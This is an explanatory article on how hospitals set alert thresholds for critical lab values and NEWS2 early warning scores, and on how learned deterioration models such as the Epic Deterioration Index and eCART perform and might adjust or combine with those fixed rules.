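# Hospital alert thresholds and clinician override: when a learned risk score should move an escalation threshold

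## How hospitals decide that a result needs urgent action

A hospital alert threshold is the value at which a laboratory result, vital sign or risk score triggers an alert. Vital signs are bedside measurements that nurses repeat through the day, such as breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and temperature. Staff can leave most of these values until the next ward round, but when one passes its threshold, they have to consider escalation, which means calling for more urgent or more senior care.

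Most thresholds are limits set in advance by fixed rules, such as telephoning the ward when an adult's potassium goes above 6.0 or calling the emergency team when the early warning score reaches 7. Hospitals increasingly also use learned scores, which estimate a patient's risk using a model fitted to past patient records. The rule and the score will sometimes conflict. The hospital then has to decide whether the score may lower the fixed limit, raise it or cancel the alert, and what evidence would justify that. Much of the answer depends on what the fixed rules already do and how well they do it.

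### From a potassium result to a telephone call

The heart tolerates only a narrow range of potassium in the blood, and too little or too much can cause a fatal rhythm disturbance. Suppose a ward patient's sample reads 6.4 millimoles per litre, above the laboratory's upper limit of 6.0 for adults. Before calling the ward, the laboratory checks that the analysis ran properly (calibration, controls, dilutions) and whether the patient has earlier critical results that the ward already knows about. *Gestión del proceso posanalítico en los laboratorios clínicos*, a Spanish guide to reporting results, sets out these steps. For potassium, staff also check whether red cells burst in the tube, because burst cells leak potassium and raise the reading. Staff then phone the ward, and one American laboratory's procedure, *Panic & Critical Result Reporting*, has them do so "day or night". Guidelines for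 inspectors from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) advise that the laboratory should record the date, the time, the result and the person who received it. The doctor on the ward decides what to do next, perhaps a heart tracing, a second sample or immediate treatment.

The pathologist George Lundberg introduced the idea of a "critical value" in 1972. He defined it as "a pathophysiologic derangement at such variance with normal as to be life threatening" unless treatment starts at once (quoted in *How do surgical pathologists evaluate critical diagnoses (critical values)?*). Laboratories also call it a panic value or alert value.

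United States law requires a laboratory to "immediately alert" whoever requested a test when the result indicates an imminently life-threatening condition or reaches "panic or alert values" (42 CFR 493.1291(g), 2011). The regulation leaves those values to the laboratory. Under section 493.1251 (eCFR, August 2026), the laboratory's procedure manual must list its panic values and its protocol for reporting them, and the laboratory director must approve, sign and date any change before staff use it. A laboratory can therefore change its potassium limit with the director's approval. But the wording of the duty makes no exception for a patient who seems to be at low risk, so staff must still report any result that reaches a listed value.

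Hospitals set their own limits, so the numbers vary. *Visualization of Critical Limits and Critical Values Facilitates Interpretation* (Shah, Dohner and colleagues, 2025) compares the lists of 50 major US medical centres. The median upper limit for adult potassium was 6.0, the same as in a 1990 survey, and individual centres ranged from 5.9 to 7.0, compared with 5.0 to 8.0 in 1990. The patient with a potassium of 6.4 would prompt a call in most of these hospitals, but not in those with a limit of 7.0. Lower limits for potassium ranged from 2.5 to 3.0. Upper limits for lactate, a marker of failing circulation, ranged from 2.0 to 8.0, and 16 of the 50 centres listed no marker of heart damage. Newborns have separate potassium limits, with a median upper limit of 6.9, so a fixed rule can account for age if someone writes a second limit.

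Hospitals set these limits on more than medical grounds. At Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, pathologists and clinicians agree on the limits every one to two years because there is no accepted standard, according to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*. Shah and colleagues found that the median lower limit for glucose is 50 milligrams per decilitre, below the 54 at which the American Diabetes Association expects low sugar to affect the brain. They suspect that hospitals take the number of calls into account. Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital*, counted 5,723 critical values in six months, of which 17.6% were potassium results. A call about an inpatient takes laboratory staff four to six minutes, based on the figures in *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat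 Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital*. One such call for each of the Spanish results would have taken between 380 and 570 hours in total.

Doctors seem to think calls about urgent results are worth the interruption. *Critical insights*, a 2026 paper on reporting in a haematology laboratory, cites a study in which 95% of physicians valued these calls and nearly two-thirds of the calls changed the patient's treatment.

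### From a set of vital signs to a rapid response team

The most common rule for vital signs in British hospitals, the National Early Warning Score, combines several measurements, whereas a potassium limit uses only one. The score dates from 2012, and the Royal College of Physicians (2017) published the current version, NEWS2. A nurse measures six vital signs, gives each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, adds 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen, and totals the points.

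| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Extra oxygen | no | | yes | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
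| Consciousness | alert | | | newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

(Some patients with chronic respiratory failure need a second oxygen scale.)

Suppose at ten in the morning a surgical patient takes 21 breaths a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.3 (1), with everything else normal, for a total of 4. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a registered nurse assesses any patient who scores 1 to 4, decides whether to escalate, and repeats the measurements at least every four to six hours. At two in the afternoon the patient takes 23 breaths a minute (2), with a saturation of 94% (1), a systolic pressure of 104 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.6 (1). The total is now 7, although each measurement has changed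 only a little.

A total score of 7 or more requires an emergency response. The nurse immediately tells the patient's medical team, at the level of specialist registrar or above, and monitoring becomes continuous. A team with critical-care skills, including managing a failing airway, comes to the bedside and considers moving the patient to intensive care or a high-dependency unit. Critical-care staff who come to ward patients who may be deteriorating are called a rapid response team or, often in British hospitals, a critical care outreach team. A total of 5 or 6 requires measurements at least hourly and an urgent assessment by someone competent with acutely ill patients, usually a ward doctor or an acute care nurse. A score of 3 in one sign, with a total below 5, also requires hourly measurements, but the patient's own doctors do the review and decide whether to escalate care.

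A laboratory's federal duty ends once it has told the right person about a critical potassium value, whereas NEWS2 also specifies who must come and how soon. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the numerical score from the system of responses around it. A good score may not help the patient if the team responds slowly.

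The name "score" can also mislead, because NEWS2 is a fixed rule in the sense used here. People chose its points and triggers, and anybody can read them off the chart. The College's working group reviewed the systems in use and set the points for NEWS partly from data and partly from clinical opinion. It then compared NEWS with 33 other scores on 198,755 sets of observations from one British hospital. NEWS was best at identifying patients who, within 24 hours, died, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

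### Counting right and wrong alerts

Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, measured how well a trigger of 5 worked at a large hospital in Birmingham. They took each patient's first NEWS2 of every 24 hours and checked whether the patient died or entered intensive care in the following 24 hours. They excluded patients for whom doctors had decided against resuscitation, and the first day of planned admissions. The hospital was recording NEWS2 at the time but still alerting on an older score, so responses to NEWS2 alerts hardly affected the counts. There were 580 deaths or intensive care admissions over 258,678 patient-days.

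| Alert when NEWS2 is | Alerts | Event followed | No event followed | Events without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 3,824 | 153 | 3,671 | 427 |
| 5 or more | 13,793 | 268 | 13,525 | 312 |
| 5 or more, or 3 in any sign | 21,833 | 288 | 21,545 | 292 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom an alert fires in time. At a trigger of 5, it was 46% (268 of 580). Specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate for whom no alert fires. Here, no alert fired on 95% of the patient-days without an event. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that fire for a patient who deteriorates. It was 1.9% (268 of 13,793), so staff would assess about 52 patients to find one who deteriorates. The alert rate is the number of alerts for a given amount of care, here 5.3 per 100 patient-days.

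A specificity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 2% look hard to reconcile. The explanation is that events are rare. If *p* is the chance of an event on any patient-day, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

In Birmingham *p* was 0.0022, so false alerts on five per cent of the uneventful days would far outnumber correct alerts on half of the eventful ones. Any alert for a rare event on a general ward has this problem, whether it comes from a hand-written rule or a model.

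Moving the trigger trades false alarms against missed events. At 7, staff would assess 25 patients per event instead of 52, but sensitivity drops to 26%. Adding a single score of 3 to the trigger of 5 brings 8,040 more alerts and detects 20 more events, or about 400 alerts for each extra event. In an earlier dataset, the Royal College of Physicians found that escalating on a single 3 raised workload by 40% and detection by 3%, so the 2017 revision stopped ranking a single 3 equally with a total of 5 and placed it lower. The number of alerts per extra event also depends on what counts as an event. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* counted four types of clinical event on a ward for frail older people and reported roughly 14 alarms for each extra event when a single 3 was added as a trigger to its own score.

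Wards also measure NEWS2 more than once a day. If every score in Birmingham had been counted, a trigger of 5 would have produced 37.6 alerts per 100 patient-days. Pankhurst and colleagues assumed that each alert would take an hour of a clinician's time and estimated a need for 7.8 full-time staff per 100 beds, or 11.0 if a 3 on any single parameter also triggered an alert. Many of the alerts would have been repeats for the same patient, since only 12.3% of patients would have reached 5 on a given day.

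Using the highest score of the day makes sensitivity look better. Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025), in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, reviewed 264 such transfers at a Norwegian hospital and found that 62% of the patients had reached a NEWS2 score of 5 in the previous 24 hours and 46% had reached 7. The patients who had not reached 5 included 13 of the 15 whose main problem was a heart attack or unstable angina, 13 of the 19 with internal bleeding, and 13 of the 17 with kidney or electrolyte disease. A patient can have a dangerous level of potassium, an electrolyte, with a normal pulse and normal breathing. The laboratory's rule and the ward's rule cover partly different patients, so good performance by NEWS2 doesn't justify relaxing a potassium limit.

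### Calling the team on any single sign

Some hospitals act on a single warning sign instead of adding up a score. At a federal hospital in North Chicago, staff telephone the intensive care unit as soon as they see any one of 14 signs, and an intensive care nurse and a resident doctor reach the bedside within ten minutes. One of the signs, "condition of concern", covers any patient the staff are worried about. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues reviewed 182 of these calls, made between July 2022 and August 2023, in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025). They also estimated what NEWS would have done instead, using the Veterans Health Administration's version, in which the team is called only when the score reaches 7.

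Gazmuri and colleagues calculated that only 10 of the 182 patients (5.5%) reached a NEWS score of 7, and 158 scored 4 or less. Yet 122 patients moved to a higher level of care, including 58 to intensive care, and 46 of those 58 had scored 4 or less. The hospital had three cardiac arrests in 3,554 admissions (0.8 per thousand), compared with a published range of 1.4 to 11.8 per thousand in veterans' hospitals. The researchers conclude that the single-sign system outperformed NEWS.

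The data do not support that conclusion. Staff had already called the team for every patient in the study, so the design could not reveal patients whom NEWS would have caught and the single signs missed. Without those patients, nobody can calculate the sensitivity of either system. Gazmuri and colleagues also gave the maximum points for the sign that prompted the call, which they describe as a bias in favour of NEWS, but they appear to have counted no points for the patient's other signs. A patient who became confused would get 3, even if a fast pulse and low blood pressure would have added 4 more. The true share reaching 7 was therefore probably higher than 5.5%, by an unknown amount. As for outcomes, 57 of the patients went to the emergency department, mostly from the hospital's nursing home, which is quite different from a ward patient entering intensive care. With only three arrests,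 the 95% interval for the arrest rate runs from about 0.2 to 2.5 per thousand, well into the range of the other hospitals.

The list of reasons for calling is still useful. Of the 245 signs behind the 182 calls, 116 had no counterpart in NEWS. "Condition of concern" was the second most common reason, after a change in mental state. This fits the Norwegian finding. Some patients need intensive care even though their vital signs don't show it, and staff still notice them.

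Single-sign rules are usually criticised for producing too many alerts, but the number depends a good deal on whether a nurse or a machine applies the rule. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions in which 44 different sets of single-sign criteria had high trigger rates. North Chicago, where a person decides whether to phone, had only about one call every two days. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, single-sign limits on continuous wireless monitors produced two alarms per patient per day. Of these alarms, 83.6% were false, although there was an alarm in the 24 hours before 13 of the 15 complications.

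### Displays, interruptions and hard stops

Hospitals can also bring the same threshold to staff's attention in different ways. A passive display, such as a potassium result in red type or the coloured bands of the NEWS2 chart, informs only staff who look at it. An interruptive alert, such as a pop-up window, a pager message or a telephone call from the laboratory, breaks into the clinician's work and requires a response, even if only to dismiss it. A hard stop blocks an action, and the clinician cannot dismiss it alone. For example, an ordering system might block a potassium infusion for the patient whose last result was 6.4 until a pharmacist or senior doctor agrees to it.

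A false alert takes only a glance if it is a colour on a chart. If it is a message summoning a doctor, it may take up the hour that Pankhurst and colleagues assumed, and a mistaken hard stop can delay treatment that the patient needs. A hospital with too many interruptions can therefore make the alert less intrusive instead of moving the threshold, although nobody may then look at it.

### What a fixed limit offers and what it leaves out

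Before 2012, British hospitals used various early warning scores, which measured different signs and assigned different points. Scores sometimes varied within one hospital, so staff who changed wards could misread them. The Royal College of Physicians thought this potentially dangerous, and considered agreeing on one score more important than continuing to debate which was best. With a fixed limit, nurses know in advance what response a score of 7 requires, and the hospital can plan staffing around it. Anyone can add up the points by hand, and after a death an investigator can check the chart to see whether the alert should have fired and whether somebody came. A fixed limit is also the same for everyone. NHS England made NEWS2 mandatory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, and the College wants electronic versions to keep the points and alert thresholds unchanged.

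The drawback is that the rule uses almost nothing else in the patient's record. The College considered adding points for age but decided against it, because age in years is a poor guide to the body's condition and its relation to acute illness is complicated. It also gave no points for other diseases, expecting their effects to appear in the vital signs. A potassium limit uses even less information. A result of 6.4 triggers the same alert in a dialysis patient whose last three results were 6.3 as in someone whose result was 4.1 yesterday. A model with access to the earlier results could distinguish the two patients.

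The same limit also means very different things on different wards. In Torvik and colleagues' hospital, 25% of all scores on the ward for lung disease, cancer and blood disorders were 5 or higher, compared with 4% on the ward for orthopaedic and ear, nose and throat surgery. Many high scores were not new either. In about half of the transfers to intensive care for which an earlier score existed, the score had not risen over the previous two days, so staff probably learned little from it.

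In practice, staff use their judgment to supply part of what the rule leaves out. The College advises that concern about a patient should always override a reassuring score. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how sufficiently senior ward nurses at Nottingham University Hospitals may stand down an alert at a score of 5 or above, for example when a treatment plan is already in place, and may escalate a patient who worries them at a lower score.

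## How a learned risk score becomes an alert

When the Nottingham nurses stand down a NEWS2 alert, they use knowledge of the patient that isn't in the chart. A learned score draws some of that knowledge from the electronic record. Before the score can trigger an alert, people have to decide what data goes into it, what it should predict and how far ahead, how high the threshold should be, how often to recalculate the score, how long to pause after an alert, and whom to notify. Each decision affects the number of alerts, but a hospital that buys its model usually makes only the later ones.

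The Epic Deterioration Index illustrates all these steps. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023).

### From the patient's record to a score

The index uses 31 measures from the patient's record. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* lists vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age among them. The index takes the most recent available value of each, according to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, a study protocol. The latest potassium value alone does not show whether a high level is new or usual for the patient.

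Other models also use a patient's recent readings. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at a hospital in Wigan, England. For each vital sign, it can use the current value and the minimum, maximum and change over the previous 12 hours. This is meant to prevent repeated alerts for a patient whose breathing is always fast.

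Records also have gaps, and how researchers fill them affects which patients trigger an alert. In Wigan, 92% of the values for BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, were missing. The researchers entered a normal value, assuming that doctors had seen no need for the test. This could keep the score low for a patient whose heart failure nobody has suspected yet, although leaving BNP out made little difference to this model.

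The next choice is which outcome the score should predict. Epic trained its index to predict an escalation of care within 12 hours (a transfer to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response or cardiac arrest team) or death within 38 hours. All of these events except death are decisions by staff, so a hospital that calls its rapid response team readily will record more events for the same amount of illness. Byrd and colleagues read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated at their Midwestern hospitals and found rapid response calls for only seven.

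The time horizon matters because more can go wrong in 24 hours than in 12. A patient with a steady 1% risk over 12 hours has a risk of about 2% over 24, and would reach an alert threshold set between those values only on the longer horizon. Distant events are also harder to predict. Researchers usually measure predictive performance with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the event than to a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Byrd and colleagues found that the index's AUC fell from 0.78 for deterioration within 3 hours to 0.71 within 72 hours, but stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 for death alone.

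The index itself is an ordinal logistic regression. A model of this kind multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, much as a nurse adds up NEWS2 points, except that a computer chose the weights to fit past records. In the textbook form, if *s* is the sum, then

probability of an outcome at least as bad as level *k* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s* − *c*ₖ)),

where the levels run from escalation to death and each has its own constant *c*ₖ. Hospitals see only a score from 0 to 100. As of 2021 Epic had not made the model's structure, parameters or training procedure public, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*.

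A competing commercial score, eCART, uses gradient-boosted trees instead. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They can combine inputs, so a fast pulse may add more risk when blood pressure is falling. A model that ranks patients better needs fewer alerts to find the same events. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared eCART with the Epic index at thresholds that caught about half of the deteriorations at the Yale New Haven hospitals. eCART was above its threshold in 3.3% of readings, compared with 8.9% for the Epic index.

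### What a score of 65 means

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk should have the event. The Epic index is not well calibrated. In Byrd and colleagues' hospitals, it overestimated risk throughout, and only 8.2% of readings of 63.9 or higher were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. Part of the gap may come from the definition of the event, since Epic also trained the index to predict rapid response calls, which the researchers could not count.

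Poor calibration doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on how the score ranks patients. If Epic halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, but a hospital that kept its threshold at 65 would get no more alerts. A hospital can tolerate poor calibration if it sets the threshold by counting the alerts and events that result. But if it wants to alert whenever the risk exceeds, say, 5%, it needs a calibrated score, because it is treating the score as a probability.

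The mix of patients in the training data can badly distort the risk a model reports. *AI Supports Cardiac Arrest Warning on Wards* describes a 2026 model whose probabilities reflect how often arrests occur in a matched dataset, in which researchers select the comparison patients, rather than on wards. Suppose researchers fit a model to equal numbers of patients with and without an arrest, and a hospital then uses it on wards where 2 patients in 1,000 have one. A reported risk of 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 1.8%. Recalibration, which refits the scale to the hospital's own event rates, can correct this without changing how patients rank by risk.

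### From a score to a page

Byrd and colleagues tested three alert thresholds during silent running, when the hospitals computed the score on live patients without showing it to staff, so no alert could influence the results. The last column of the table combines their figures with the number of times the index is recalculated each day (96, or once every 15 minutes).

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Readings at or above it, per 100 patients per day |
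|---|---|---|---|
| 37.4 | 50% | 2.1% | about 1,500 |
| 63.9 | 11% | 8.2% | about 80 |
| 68.3 | 8% | 10.0% | about 50 |

Most of these readings are repeats for the same patients, so the share of patients who ever reach the threshold better reflects the workload. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used a threshold of 65 at Stanford. In local testing, sensitivity and positive predictive value had both been 20% at that threshold. About 8% of patients reached it. At Yale New Haven, 10.5% of patients would have reached a threshold of 54, and 33.5% would have reached 41.

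Hospitals with the same software set different alert thresholds. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, sends an alert when a patient's score exceeds 60. A patient with a score of 62 would get a visit there but not at Stanford.

A single threshold also works differently across age groups. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and positive predictive value, Byrd and colleagues found that sensitivity in patients under 60 was only 56% of that in older patients, while alerts for the younger group were correct about one and a half times as often. The threshold was in effect stricter for younger patients. The Royal College of Physicians avoided giving points for age in NEWS2, but a hospital that adopts the Epic index accepts age as an input, whether or not it has considered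 the consequences.

The recalculation interval has a limited effect because the inputs often don't change between runs. Between the surgical patient's vital signs at ten in the morning and those at two in the afternoon, the index would run about 16 times, mostly on the ten o'clock measurements. Only a new laboratory result or nursing assessment could change it much, but each recalculation is another chance to cross the threshold, perhaps briefly. The University of Michigan's own score, MCURES, runs every four hours from 1 am to 9 pm on eight inputs. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* compared the two using the highest Epic score in each four-hour period. An alert based on the highest of 16 scores will fire at least as often as one based on any single score at the same threshold.

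When a risk score is recalculated often, staff can be paged repeatedly about the same patient unless the system pauses after each page. Duke University Hospital has run its own model since May 2025 on intermediate and stepdown units, which care for patients too ill for an ordinary ward but not ill enough for intensive care. The model estimates the risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours and updates every 20 minutes, so without a pause, a patient who stayed above the threshold all day would trigger 72 pages. Duke first used a four-hour pause, which reduces this to six pages, and now uses a six-hour pause, which reduces it to four. The Duke Institute of Health Innovation, which helped build the system, counted 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays by mid-April 2026, nearly three per stay. It reports a rate of 8.7 pages a day, but the total averages about 12 a day since launch, so the longer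 pause and the exclusion of patients on comfort care may have reduced the number.

The drawback is that if a patient gets much worse an hour after the first page, the system will not send another page for five hours. Staff who have just seen the patient and found nothing alarming must then notice the decline themselves. RWJBarnabas also withholds alerts for patients who are already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or who have had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

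Finally, the hospital has to decide who receives the alert. At Stanford it goes to the patient's own nurse and doctor, who meet and work through a checklist but need not take any specific action. RWJBarnabas sends it to the rapid response team's phones. At Duke it goes to the charge nurse of a patient response team. The Duke alert includes the patient's record number, bed, risk category and time of calculation, but not the reason for the high score, though Duke plans to add some clinical context. A central team gets every alert, while a bedside nurse gets only those for a few patients, so a threshold that is tolerable for the nurse can exhaust the team. At Duke Regional Hospital, the project team will set the thresholds partly by how much work the nurses can take on. A threshold chosen this way depends on staffing as well as patient risk, so there is no reason to expect it to suit another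 hospital.

### Triage in the emergency department

Emergency departments use risk models earlier in a patient's care than wards do. A triage model typically runs once, on arrival, when the patient may have no laboratory results and no earlier vital signs to compare. Staff will assess everyone in the waiting room anyway, so a high score moves a patient up the queue or towards a monitored bed, whereas a ward alert would call staff away from other patients.

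The scores also predict different outcomes. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a reweighted version of NEWS that adds age and sex. Its developers fitted it to 95,553 patients in Dutch emergency departments to predict death at any time during the hospital stay, then tested it on 14,809 patients in Denmark. In the Dutch data its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for NEWS, which underestimated the risk of older patients and overestimated that of the youngest. An Epic model predicts whether an emergency patient will need an inpatient bed, which is useful for planning but doesn't measure how much danger the patient is in. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, cite a test of it with an AUC of 0.84 on 329,194 patients, 25% of whom were admitted.

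An alert's positive predictive value is higher when the outcome is more common. A model with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% would have a positive predictive value of 77% for an event that happens to a quarter of patients, but only 7% for an event that follows 0.7% of readings, as in the hospitals Byrd and colleagues studied. A hospital can therefore learn little from a triage threshold about where to set one on a ward.

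### Six scores on the same patients

Edelson and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fixed rules and learned scores. They compared six scores on 362,926 adult stays on medical and surgical wards at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. Three were fixed rules: NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). The other three were the Epic index, eCART and the Rothman Index, another commercial product. The study tested how well each score predicted death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours. In all, 4.6% of patients had one of these outcomes.

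A score of 7 on one scale has no natural equivalent on another, so the researchers matched each score's thresholds to those of NEWS. For a lower alert, they chose the value at which each score's sensitivity was closest to that of NEWS at 5. For a higher alert, they matched each score's specificity to that of NEWS at 7. The last three columns refer to the higher alert.

| Score | AUC | Positive predictive value, lower alert | Positive predictive value, higher alert | Stays with an alert | Deteriorating patients found | Median warning |
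|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 12.9% | 76% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 13.9% | 65% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 14.2% | 67% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 8.0% | 47% | 0 hours |
| Epic index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 10.5% | 54% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 16.7% | 65% | 5 hours |

At the lower alert, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 who deteriorated. At the higher alert, it would have found 1,473 more of the patients who deteriorated while flagging 4,809 fewer patients overall. These results strongly support letting eCART replace a NEWS trigger, at least in these hospitals. The same table is evidence against replacing NEWS with the Epic index, which did worse than NEWS even though a nurse can add up a NEWS score by hand. A hospital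 therefore cannot assume that a score fitted to data is better than its fixed rule.

The column of warning times mixes how often a score gave warning with how early it did, because the researchers counted a warning of zero hours for every event that a score missed. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the events, so its median had to be zero however early it flagged the rest. The Epic index's median of one hour has much the same explanation.

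There are other reasons for caution. Edelson owns shares in the company that sells eCART, and Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from its patent. The researchers calculated eCART and the three fixed rules afterwards from the records, while the Epic and Rothman scores ran live and clinicians could see them. If staff acted on a high Epic score and prevented a transfer, the alert would count as false. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which is somewhat reassuring. The comparison also doesn't show how many deteriorations staff had already noticed. Byrd and colleagues' review of records suggests the number could be large. They judged 39 of 43 deteriorations unlikely or clearly impossible to prevent, mostly because staff already knew the patients were critically ill.

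The predictive values also apply only to hospitals with similar event rates. A NEWS threshold of 5 at Yale had about the same sensitivity and specificity as a NEWS2 threshold of 5 in Birmingham, but its predictive value was five times as high because events were about five times as common at Yale.

### Later tests, and the Epic Sepsis Model

Later results for the Epic index are similar. Patel and colleagues combined seven studies and found an average AUC of 0.79, with individual results from 0.63 to 0.85. Two-thirds of the patients came from the Yale comparison, so this is only partly independent confirmation. In at least two other studies, the index appeared to do better than NEWS. Edelson and colleagues suggest that one of these results may be due to how the study defined events, because it counted rapid response calls. If staff could see the Epic score when deciding whether to call, the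 score would have helped cause the events it predicted.

The Wigan model's red alert had a positive predictive value of 60%, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at a threshold of 7. Much of the difference may come from where the hospital set the alert threshold. Joshi and colleagues found that a score of 20 on their model performed about as well as NEWS2 at 7, then set the amber alert at 50 and the red alert at 80 to favour precision. The main test group had 2,625 patients, of whom about 87 deteriorated. Logistic regression and boosted trees fitted to the same hospital's data did worse than NEWS2.

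Relying on a vendor's figures can mislead hospitals, as earlier experience with another Epic product shows. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%, according to figures reproduced by Patel and colleagues. A later test at the same university, also with a threshold of 6, found a positive predictive value of 8%. Another study found AUCs across nine hospitals ranging from 0.54, hardly better than chance, to 0.72.

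Epic's second version lets hospitals fit the model to their own patients, which could address some of the variation between hospitals. The company recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department visits to do this. Patel and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2025, knew of only one published external test of the second version, in an emergency department. We therefore can't assume that it performs as poorly as the first version, or that it does better on the wards.

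### Where a better model helps

A higher AUC may not lead to much better decisions. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a 2025 preprint, compares how well NEWS and simpler and more complex scores predict death within 24 hours, using 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. NEWS had an AUC of 0.902. NEWS-Light, which leaves out blood pressure and temperature, had an AUC of 0.879, and adding age and sex to NEWS-Light raised it to 0.908. The most complex score, a boosted-tree model that also uses laboratory results and medical history, had an AUC of 0.932.

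The researchers then calculated net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones, weighted by the harm they do. The boosted-tree model's advantage over NEWS was at most 1.8 additional correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients, and NEWS's advantage over NEWS-Light was at most 1.7.

The model's benefit differs greatly between patients, which the average does not show. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026, with slightly fewer admissions and a maximum gain of 1.9 per 10,000. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study's results by risk group. The model's advantage over NEWS was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because net benefit cannot exceed the share of patients who have the event, and far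 more of the high-scoring patients die. NEWS also already triggers an emergency response for these high-scoring patients, so a better model can help staff decide whom to see first, or perhaps which alerts to stand down, but it cannot newly identify them. For a hospital that wants a model to find patients whom NEWS misses, the relevant figure is the small gain of 0.9 per 10,000.

That conclusion holds only for deaths within a day. In the Norwegian study, most patients with heart attacks or internal bleeding had not reached a NEWS2 of 5 before they went to intensive care. The Danish study would count such patients only if they died within 24 hours. Treatment also complicates the count, because a patient whom staff rescue after a high score looks like a false alarm. The researchers tried to correct for this with propensity score weighting, which estimates each patient's chance of treatment from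 the record and reweights the data accordingly, but this method cannot account for unrecorded reasons for treatment.

The preprint also estimates that NEWS-Light could free the time of 98 full-time staff a year. Yesil suggests using simplified scores for low-risk patients, for whom the loss from leaving out blood pressure and temperature was only 0.1 per 10,000, compared with 60.2 per 10,000 at a NEWS of 7 or more. However, nurses cannot know that a patient's current NEWS is between 0 and 4 until they have measured blood pressure and temperature.

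## Ways of combining a fixed rule with a learned score

Hospitals that buy a learned score rarely switch off their fixed rules, some of which are compulsory, so they usually add the score to a rule that already produces alerts. They can combine the two in five ways.

| Arrangement | When staff get an alert | Can a patient lose an alert from the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | The rule or the score fires | No |
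| Agreement | The rule and the score both fire | Yes |
| Suppression | The rule fires, unless the score is very low | Yes |
| Shifted limit | The measurement passes a limit that depends on the score | Yes, if the score raises the limit |
| Routing | The rule fires, and the score sets the urgency or the recipient | No, but help may come later |

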